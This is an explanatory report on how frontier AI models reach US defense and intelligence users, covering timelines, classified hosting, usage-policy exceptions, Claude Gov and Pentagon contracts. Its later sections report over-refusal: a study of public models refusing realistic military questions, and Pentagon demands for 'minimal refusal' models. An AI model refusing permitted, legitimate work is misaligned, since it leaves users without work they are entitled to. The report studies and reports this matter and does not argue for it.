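# Government-first and defense-only deployment of frontier AI models

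## What is government-first or defense-only deployment?

Government-first deployment means supplying an AI model, or one of its capabilities, to government users before the public can use it. In defense-only deployment, defense or intelligence users receive a model or capability that the public never gets. Both practices involve a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which sell much the same technology to consumers, businesses and governments. The best-documented customers are the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) and US intelligence agencies.

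Most government use of AI is neither government-first nor defense-only. A Pentagon employee who opens a chatbot at work usually gets a product that civilians have had for months. The known cases of earlier or exclusive access mostly involve AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at the time. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for the US Congress, adds that developers train such models on large datasets and that the models serve many applications. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is no longer a frontier model. An executive order of June 2026 introduced a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order leaves the threshold to classified tests, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced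 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the points that Congress might consider.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or places them with a cloud company, and customers send in text and get text back. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. In principle a developer could show officials an open-weight model before publishing it, but the White House told the major companies in August 2026 that its pre-release testing programme would exclude such models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

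Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and so its behaviour, at a fraction of the cost of building a new model. For example, it can change how often the model refuses, or declines to do what the user asks. Refusals are part of a developer's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will do.

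A usage policy, by contrast, is the developer's written rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon, for example, rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons systems, according to company principles quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Safeguards act on each request, whereas a usage policy binds the customer and works only if somebody notices a breach. A model can therefore carry out a request that the contract forbids, or refuse one that it allows.

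The remaining terms concern where a model runs. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level (IL), based on how sensitive the data they may hold is. IL5 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but has restrictions on access and handling. IL6 and above are for classified data. The US military also has separate computer networks for classified data, including SIPRNet and, for top-secret material, JWICS. Its unclassified network, NIPRNet, is connected to the internet. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes SIPRNet and JWICS as air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. An AI model on an air-gapped network also has no connection to its developer's systems. Commercial chatbots normally run on servers that users reach over the internet, so someone has to install a working copy of the model inside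 the air-gapped network.

### Four arrangements

The government ordinarily gets a model after the public does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and to federal customers in August, Defense One reported. Federal customers use it through a government edition, which is a commercial assistant that the supplier hosts and administers to meet government security rules while leaving the model mostly unchanged. The wait can be much longer than a month. The public has had ChatGPT since November 2022, but Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added it to its AI tools for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing.

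Officials treat this lag as a defect. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed its chief digital and AI office to make sure that suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon made this "a primary procurement criterion", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the goal is called "AI model parity". This is a modest goal, since it only requires catching up with the public within a month.

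In June, President Trump ordered defense and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) took the phrase as a tacit admission that classification and procurement bureaucracy had left military users behind the commercial market. This is the natural reading, and it counts against the common picture of a state that routinely has better AI than its citizens. However, the memorandum provides for a classified annex, so the published text is not the whole policy.

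Sometimes the government gets the same model earlier. Clean examples are scarce, but the closest is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations for the United States, was already using it. Harris and Cho recount that the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, which Anthropic called a "Mythos-class model" made safe for general use. The NSA thus had a lead of at least seven weeks over the public, but not over private industry, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to some 40 or 50 organisations, including companies. The public also didn't get quite the same thing in June, since Fable 5 was a different release intended for general use.

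In a third arrangement, the government gets a custom model tuned for national-security work. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models for US national-security customers, and only people who work in classified environments can use them, so this is defense-only deployment in the strict sense. Anthropic says the models refuse less when handling classified information and better understand intelligence and defense documents. They differ from the public models mainly in behaviour suited to classified work, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that they are a generation ahead. NSPM-11 lets agencies use customised models where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, so the White House treats customisation as the fallback. Customisation is nevertheless spreading. By September 2026 the Pentagon had "military-tuned" frontier models in early deployment, according to *DOD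 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Finally, the government may get a capability that the public does not. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, it released Mythos 5 to what it called "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers", in collaboration with the US government. OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Daybreak, for authorised security work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists among its recipients NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Few of these are military bodies, and some Mythos 5 recipients are private firms. Such cases should therefore be labelled "vetted users" rather than "defense-only", meaning organisations, public or private, that the developer or the government approves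 one by one.

One government can be in all of these positions at once. In August 2026, the Pentagon's office staff were still waiting for ChatGPT, while the NSA, part of the same department, had a model that Anthropic would not sell to the public.

### Testing access and operational access

"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that August. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, installing a version inside a government system, or receiving one for security testing.

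Testing access lets officials set a model tasks, measure what it can do and report the results to the developer or to other officials, while operational access lets them use the model in their work. The main American body for testing is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department (América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reported that it took the name CAISSI in 2026). It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, when The Decoder published *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give it versions with reduced safeguards. These are useful for finding out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but the version tested may be one that no agency would give its staff.

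Events in April 2026 show why it matters to distinguish testing a model from deploying it. The US government had Mythos Preview that month: CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job includes helping to secure banks and power plants, had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA got full access only around 10 June and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. Anyone who mistook CAISI's tests for deployment would have thought the country's civilian cyber defenders had the model nearly two months before they did.

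Government deployment is also easily confused with the pre-release testing window that Trump created on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under this voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service describes the window as time to examine new systems. To deploy a model, an agency would need an approved place for it on its network, accounts for its staff, permission to feed in its data and some assurance that the model will still be available next month, none of which a test provides.

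The 30-day period in the executive order is also separate from the one in the Pentagon's January strategy. The order's period is for examining a model before its release to partners, while the strategy's is for putting a model into use after its public release.

In practice, the NSA blurs the line between testing a model and using it. Officials told The New York Times, whose reporting Defense One relays, that the agency was using Mythos experimentally. It was using the model to test the defenses of US military networks, which is operational work. It was also evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, which is at least partly a test of the model. Under the executive order, the NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so the agency may judge a model while being one of its most eager users.

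Operational access can also end abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, so parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

### First outside the company

"Government-first" usually means that the government gets a commercial model before anyone else outside the company, because the developer's own staff use it first. Researchers run the model during training, safety teams look for ways to make it misbehave, and engineers commonly use it to write the company's software before anyone outside has an account. The executive order invites developers to consult officials about "model(s) under development", which implies that the company already has something to show them.

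Internal use counts as deployment because employees do real work with the model and run into real faults. But they are an unrepresentative sample of users because they are few compared with the public, know the product unusually well, and can complain to its developers in person.

### A short chronology

Commercial models reached classified networks in 2024. In May, Microsoft announced that it had installed a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped system for US intelligence agencies. A company executive told Manson (2024), of Bloomberg, that no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet. In June, Anthropic stated that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. The two claims are compatible if Microsoft counts as the host of OpenAI's model and not as its developer. Anthropic later said that it had deployed Claude partly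 through the software contractor Palantir, which built the model into working tools on classified networks.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The arrangement with Anthropic broke down in February 2026, when the company insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from military use of its models. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms with eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, for using AI on its classified systems.

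The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the executive order in June brought government-first access to public attention. By August, Defense One still could not confirm that any developer had handed over a model under the order's voluntary scheme. Vincent reported that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

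## How does a commercial model reach classified networks?

Most of the models on government networks began as commercial products. Before an analyst can use one on secret data, its supplier needs a contract, space in a government-only cloud, a security authorization and a working copy inside the isolated network. Each new version has to repeat some of these steps, and in the meantime the public moves on to a newer one.

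### Purchase and hosting

Buying a model takes less time than deploying it. On 14 July 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, announced a government division and a place on the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue from which every federal agency can buy. A week earlier, Grok had produced racist comments after an update, as Mathews (2025) noted in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Pentagon staff waited 413 days after the announcement for Grok for Government, the government edition, to appear on the department's main AI portal.

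Hosting takes longer because agencies with sensitive data cannot use the same servers as everyone else. Microsoft's Azure Government is a physically isolated copy of its commercial cloud, open only to federal, state, local and tribal governments. Microsoft has further copies for secret and top-secret data. *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds* (Waters, 2021) reports that the top-secret copy opened in August 2021. Microsoft has to add a commercial service to each copy separately. In *Azure Government*, Sanfilippo (2024), an analyst who spent 14 years at Microsoft, warns customers that the arrival of a given service "isn't entirely predictable or assured".

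Each copy also needs enough suitable AI chips of its own. The list of posts on Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog shows that the company announced Nvidia's H200 chips for its secret and top-secret clouds on 4 December 2025. Six weeks later, it announced a new OpenAI model for those clouds. Microsoft did not link the two announcements.

Google separates government customers by software inside its commercial cloud instead of building physically separate data centres. Karen Dahut, who runs its public-sector business, claimed that this lets Google get commercial software accredited faster than its competitors (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). The dates below do little to support that claim.

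In January 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Gov, its first government edition, 26 months after releasing ChatGPT to the public. Agencies could run it in Microsoft's commercial or government cloud, with administrative controls to help them comply with federal cybersecurity rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Even with these controls, an agency needs approval to put its data into the system.

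### Security authorization

That approval is an authorization to operate, an official's written decision to accept the risk of running a system. The rules for granting it vary across the government. Civilian agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets many agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service. Its High level is the strictest. For the Pentagon, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) authorizes services at each Impact Level. Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503.

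Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models, received its approvals one at a time. Microsoft announced FedRAMP High approval on 12 August 2024 and added on 3 September that DISA had approved the service for IL4 and IL5. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), dated 16 January, announced authorization for top-secret work. DISA approved the service for IL6, which covers secret data, in early February, according to Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. Separate authorities grant these approvals, so a service can be cleared for top-secret work before secret work, as Azure OpenAI was.

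Most of the work behind an approval concerns the environment the model will run in. A former defense official who took part in such tests described the process to Tucker as "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. DISA builds this environment, while the NSA looks for ways attackers might get into it or the model might get out.

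ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal 203 days after OpenAI announced that it would. OpenAI made the announcement on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, an OpenAI official expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July, but it arrived on 31 August.

### Installation on an isolated network

In addition to the paperwork, an air-gapped network requires the supplier to get a copy of the weights and all the supporting software running inside it.

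Microsoft had offered a top-secret cloud since 2021, but it needed 18 months to get its GPT-4-based model running for US intelligence agencies, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). The work included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, admitted that his team did not know how to approach the project when they began in 2022. They started before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 and finished about 14 months after that release.

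Chappell described the installed model as static, able to read files but not learn from them. A commercial chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation either, but its developer may later train a new model on what consumers typed. Microsoft, by contrast, promises that prompts in its top-secret cloud never reach OpenAI.

The service went live on 2 May 2024, and Chappell estimated that about 10,000 people could in theory have access. But the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, so analysts might not yet have been able to use it. Microsoft announced top-secret authorization for Azure OpenAI more than eight months later, and by then it named GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4.

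Anthropic, which has no government cloud of its own, relied on Amazon's to run Claude for Palantir's classified customers in 2024. This arrangement spares a developer the work of building and certifying a classified data centre, but before customers can use a new version of Claude, Amazon has to install it and Palantir has to check that its own tools still work.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic has since shown how long it takes to replace a model on these networks. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent. The Palantir work had moved "months ago". Palantir was already an early user of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's classified clouds, which may have helped it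 switch. An intermediary can make it easier to change developers even if it delays new versions.

### Updates

Commercial users often get a new model overnight without doing anything. In a government cloud, somebody has to install it, and the old one can stay in service for a long time. In a February 2025 copy of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*, the newest chat models on the standard list were GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The GPT-4o offered was the original version of 13 May 2024, although OpenAI had produced a newer one that November, so two people using GPT-4o could be using different models.

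Agencies' use of older models is partly deliberate, because an agency that has tested its procedures on one model has reason to keep it. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the November 2024 version of GPT-4o from Azure Government in October 2026. It suggested GPT-4.1 as the replacement, a model from April 2025 that would stay available until October 2027.

Updates can also be fast once the cloud, the service and the authorization exist. Microsoft (2025) released GPT-5.2 to commercial customers on 11 December 2025. It put the same model into its secret and top-secret clouds 35 days later, on 15 January 2026. *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) attributes the accelerated schedule to demand from government customers. Microsoft's earlier investment probably mattered at least as much, because it had spent 18 months on the first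 isolated model and could reuse much of that work for GPT-5.2.

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI assistants. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a single supplier, Google, offering Gemini for Government. Staff learned of it from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, cleared up the confusion in a memo, writing that he expected every member to log in and use AI daily.

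Dahut claimed the platform had half a million users within a week and a million within a month. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million by 2 July 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* quoted the department's 31 August figure of "more than 1.7 million unique users" out of a workforce of over three million. Sign-ups had therefore nearly stopped over the summer, before the two new assistants arrived.

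A unique user may have logged in only once, out of curiosity or because Hegseth told everyone to. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* treated the June total as a count of daily users, which would mean much heavier use, but this is probably a mistake because the department's own totals count unique users. The same article also listed ChatGPT and Grok as already on the platform more than two months before they were. In April Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, said over 1.3 million people were "actively" using GenAI.mil, but without a definition of active use, the figure doesn't show how many people rely on it.

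ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August 2026. Grok was also late. Pentagon leaders had promised it for "early 2026", according to an article on the website of JTNC, a military networking office. Both products are cleared for IL5. ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside the Pentagon's environment and does not use it for training. The products are expected to be used for paperwork in planning, logistics, contracting and travel. Officials told Tucker that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.

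The government edition had fewer functions than the commercial product and ran an older model. It started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Department of War promised more features "over time". Its "Offline Search" has to be refreshed as new information appears. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work, staff had version 5.4 for now and would "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra.

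GenAI.mil is still an unclassified service, although the Pentagon's strategy calls for giving staff leading models "at all classification levels". The department made separate agreements in May 2026 for its IL6 and IL7 networks, as Noury reported in Military Times.

### How long governments have waited

The table compares when the public or ordinary businesses could first use a model with when government users could. For GPT-4o, the public or business date is the release of the original version. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, it is the commercial release on Microsoft's AI platform. GPT-5.6 was released there on 9 July 2026, according to a post by Microsoft (2026).

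| Model and government route | Public or commercial release | Government availability | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, isolated installation for intelligence agencies | March 2023 | 2 May 2024 (live, not yet accredited) | about 410 |
| GPT-4o, Azure Government | 13 May 2024 | 12 August 2024 (FedRAMP High approval) | 91 |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft's top-secret cloud | 13 May 2024 | 16 January 2025 (authorization announced) | 248 |
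| Claude, through Palantir and Amazon | version missing | 2024, day missing | unknown |
| GPT-5.1, Azure Government | November 2025 | date missing; on the list by June 2026 | unknown |
| GPT-5.2, Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GenAI.mil | February 2026 | April 2026 | about 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Terra, GenAI.mil | date missing | 31 August 2026 | unknown |
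| Grok for Government, GenAI.mil | version missing | 31 August 2026 | unknown |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's federal customers | 9 July 2026 | August 2026, day missing | 23 to 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, GenAI.mil | 9 July 2026 | not available on 31 August 2026 | more than 53 |
| GPT-5.6, Azure Government | 9 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 62 |

The gaps have shrunk since 2024, most clearly in the top-secret cloud, where the wait fell from 248 days for GPT-4o to 35 for GPT-5.2. Part of that drop came about because GPT-4o had to wait for the whole service to be authorized, but 35 days is still remarkably short for an air-gapped network.

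A higher classification did not always mean a longer wait. GPT-5.2 reached top-secret users faster than GPT-5.6 reached the unclassified Azure Government cloud. Suppliers and agencies decide which networks to serve first, so a model's lag depends on their priorities as well as on the security rules. Google took eight weeks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a time Dahut cited as proof of speed. That was only about six days faster than Microsoft's 62 days for GPT-5.6, and three weeks slower than Microsoft's best.

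The same model can also arrive on different dates by different routes. Some federal customers had GPT-5.6 from OpenAI in August, while Pentagon staff on GenAI.mil still had version 5.4 at the end of the month. Any claim about when "the government" got a model should therefore name the office and the network.

### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

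The wording requires arrangements that make deployment within 30 days possible, but it doesn't require every model to meet that deadline. It also doesn't specify which networks count, or whether a trial version for a few users would qualify as deployment.

Along with the target, Hegseth introduced measures to reduce the delays described above. He told officials to accept one another's security authorizations more readily and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to the memo, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its users intend.

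No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has regularly met the 30-day target. GPT-5.2 missed it by five days, though OpenAI had released that model before the strategy existed. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about eight weeks to reach general use on GenAI.mil, but it had been in preview there for "several weeks" before that, so some users may have had it within about 30 days. GPT-5.6 was a fairer test because it came out six months after Hegseth's order, and the portal still lacked it 53 days after its commercial release. The federal customers who got it in August may have had it in time, but without the exact date or a list of the agencies, this doesn't show that the Pentagon met the target. The strategy requires monthly reports to senior officials on how quickly its main projects deploy AI, and publishing them would show whether the Pentagon is meeting the target.

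### Early or late?

Even if the Pentagon met its target, staff would not have what they can get at home. One US official told Vincent in September 2026 that with a personal Claude subscription they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares Claude with a portal that doesn't offer Claude. The official's specific complaints are more informative. GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software call a model, and it could not work inside the official's inbox. The official also could not build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision.

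The complaint about agents is puzzling because Nextgov had reported in April that users had built more than 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil with a Google tool. The official may have meant agents that can act across email and other office systems. Either way, these problems concern what the model connects to, so a newer model would not fix them. Each new connection would need its own security review.

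Government users have therefore received ordinary commercial models later than the public, by at least three weeks in every case with usable dates and by more than a year in the earliest. The typical wait is probably longer than the table suggests, because suppliers seldom announce that a model is still unavailable. Microsoft's government blog lists no new OpenAI model for its classified clouds between April 2025 and January 2026, while the public got both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The lag may look shorter in future if officials delay more public releases for vetting, but government users would not get the models any sooner.

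## How is a model changed for national-security users?

Government editions mostly run the same model as the commercial product. When national-security users need something different, a developer can rewrite the usage policy, give the model new standing instructions, adjust the filters around it, or train it further, which is the only one of these changes that alters the weights.

One change often has little effect without another. For example, a contract may allow an intelligence analyst to use the model to trace a foreign officer's movements from intercepted messages, but the model may still refuse because its developer trained it to decline such requests from the public.

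### The usage policy

A developer can change its usage policy for a customer by contract, without any engineering. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using people's location, communications or associations to track them without their consent, and names "battlefield management" as an example. It also forbids building software for targeting weapons. However, Anthropic may agree to different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it considers the contract and the safeguards adequate.

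Anthropic described its first exceptions in 2024, when it put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies could use the models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious hacking still applied.

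Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) gives much the same account and adds domestic surveillance to the uses that remain banned. In deciding on exceptions, Anthropic considers each agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the company's grade for models that need its baseline protections. Anthropic has released its strongest models under the stricter Level 3 since May 2025, so on a literal reading no agency could get an exception for them. The page may be out of date, since the general usage policy contains no such limit.

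The published rules are also a poor guide to what the military does with Claude. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That use is hard to reconcile with a policy that keeps the weapons ban even for government customers. Anthropic may have agreed to broader terms in an unpublished contract, or the military may have exceeded the terms without the company noticing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in one of the deadliest strikes.

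Small differences in policy wording can matter a great deal to an agency. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow any monitoring the law authorises. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance had fewer exceptions.

### Instructions and filters

A system prompt is text, usually hidden from the user, that the operator places before every conversation. The operator can use it to tell the model who its users are and what work they do. On a classified network, for example, the operator could explain that documents marked "secret" are routine there. The operator can rewrite a system prompt or undo the change in minutes. But the model does not always follow the prompt, especially where it conflicts with the model's training, and no system prompt can make a model proficient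 in a language it handles poorly.

Filters are programs, often small AI models called classifiers, that check what users send and what the model produces. They can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Because filters are separate from the model, an operator can loosen them without retraining the model. Anthropic already loosens filters for some civilians, such as security researchers who pass its verification.

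It is unclear how far suppliers have loosened their filters for the Pentagon. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, February 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military systems. Axios did not specify which safeguards, and may have meant usage policies rather than filters.

OpenAI gave a very different description of its agreement for classified networks, signed later that month. According to Outlook Business's *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, the company keeps full control of its safeguards, runs and updates its own classifiers, and does not supply "guardrails-off" models. The two accounts cover different agreements, so both may be right. If so, the Pentagon would, oddly, have looser safeguards on its office chatbots than on its classified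 systems.

### Claude Gov

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top-secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). Gizmodo later reported that Claude Gov had FedRAMP High authorization. FedRAMP covers unclassified systems, so either a version existed outside classified networks or someone confused Claude Gov with Anthropic's ordinary government edition.

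Anthropic said its national-security models refuse fewer requests involving classified information and better understand intelligence and defense documents. It also said they are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis.

The reduction in refusals is the easiest change to explain. A document marked "top secret" that someone pastes into a public chatbot is probably a leak, which is a reason for the model to refuse, but an analyst on a top-secret network handles such documents all day. Anthropic could have reduced these refusals with a system prompt, looser filters or further training, and it did not specify which it used. Improving the models' command of a dialect, though, almost certainly required further training. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public-sector business,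 said in a press release that the company had "custom-built" the models using feedback from government customers.

Anthropic also stated that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Taken at face value, this means Anthropic tested the altered models as well as the public ones they came from, as a careful developer should. But standard safety tests typically count refusing a dangerous request as a success, so if Claude Gov refuses less, it may do worse on some of them by design. Anthropic would then have had to decide how much worse was acceptable.

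The announcement does not explain how Anthropic made that decision, which public model Claude Gov came from, how often it refuses requests or how it scored on any test. Anthropic publishes a detailed report of test results, called a system card, with each major public model. For Claude Gov it offered a few paragraphs and an email address for interested agencies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the topics the model will now discuss could reveal what the agencies are working on, but the name of the base model and the overall test scores would reveal much less.

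The Pentagon's decision to replace Claude Gov had little to do with how the model behaved. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", Vincent reported, and the company insisted on contractual limits. Emil Michael, who ran the Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic, said military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was not a neutral judge, since he had just spent months replacing Anthropic.

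### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also wanted OpenAI to supply a model that refused less, according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and published in September 2026. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labelled P00003, required the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates", but it does not define "minimal" or specify which requests the models should accept.

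OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had removed it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about P00003, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told its reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, offered a full account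 of the mistake and then stopped replying.

The other papers do not show which wording OpenAI accepted. OpenAI and the government both signed a document on 6 February 2026, but it shows only that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. An amendment of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

OpenAI's denial is plausible. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and the company would take a considerable risk by denying something a court case may soon expose. The Pentagon's denial is weaker because a contract that a later amendment replaced might not count as "active". However, nobody has denied that OpenAI was developing Mission Models, and the heading in the February amendment suggests that it was.

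Both sides also say the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, which fits what its leaders were saying at the time. In January, Pete Hegseth complained about models that "won't allow you to fight wars", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In February, a senior official told reporters that military operations need tools without built-in limitations and that the military was responsible for using them legally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

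Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal likely meant "little or no safeguards". This goes further than the text, since a model that almost never refuses can still have filters around it and people checking how staff use it. Her reading would be right if the Pentagon also had the filters removed, but the published papers don't show whether it did.

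### How often do public models refuse military questions?

The way public models handle questions about war helps explain the Pentagon's request. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) tested 31 of these models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, mostly by one with 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans had to write realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers then searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't" and had another model judge whether the flagged answers were refusals, evasions or admissions of ignorance.

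The table gives results for some of the better-known models. The last column covers 1,500 questions that other AI models wrote as variations on the veterans' questions.

| Model | Answered, veterans' questions | Refused | Evasive or blank | Refused, AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
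| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 14.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% | 29.2% |
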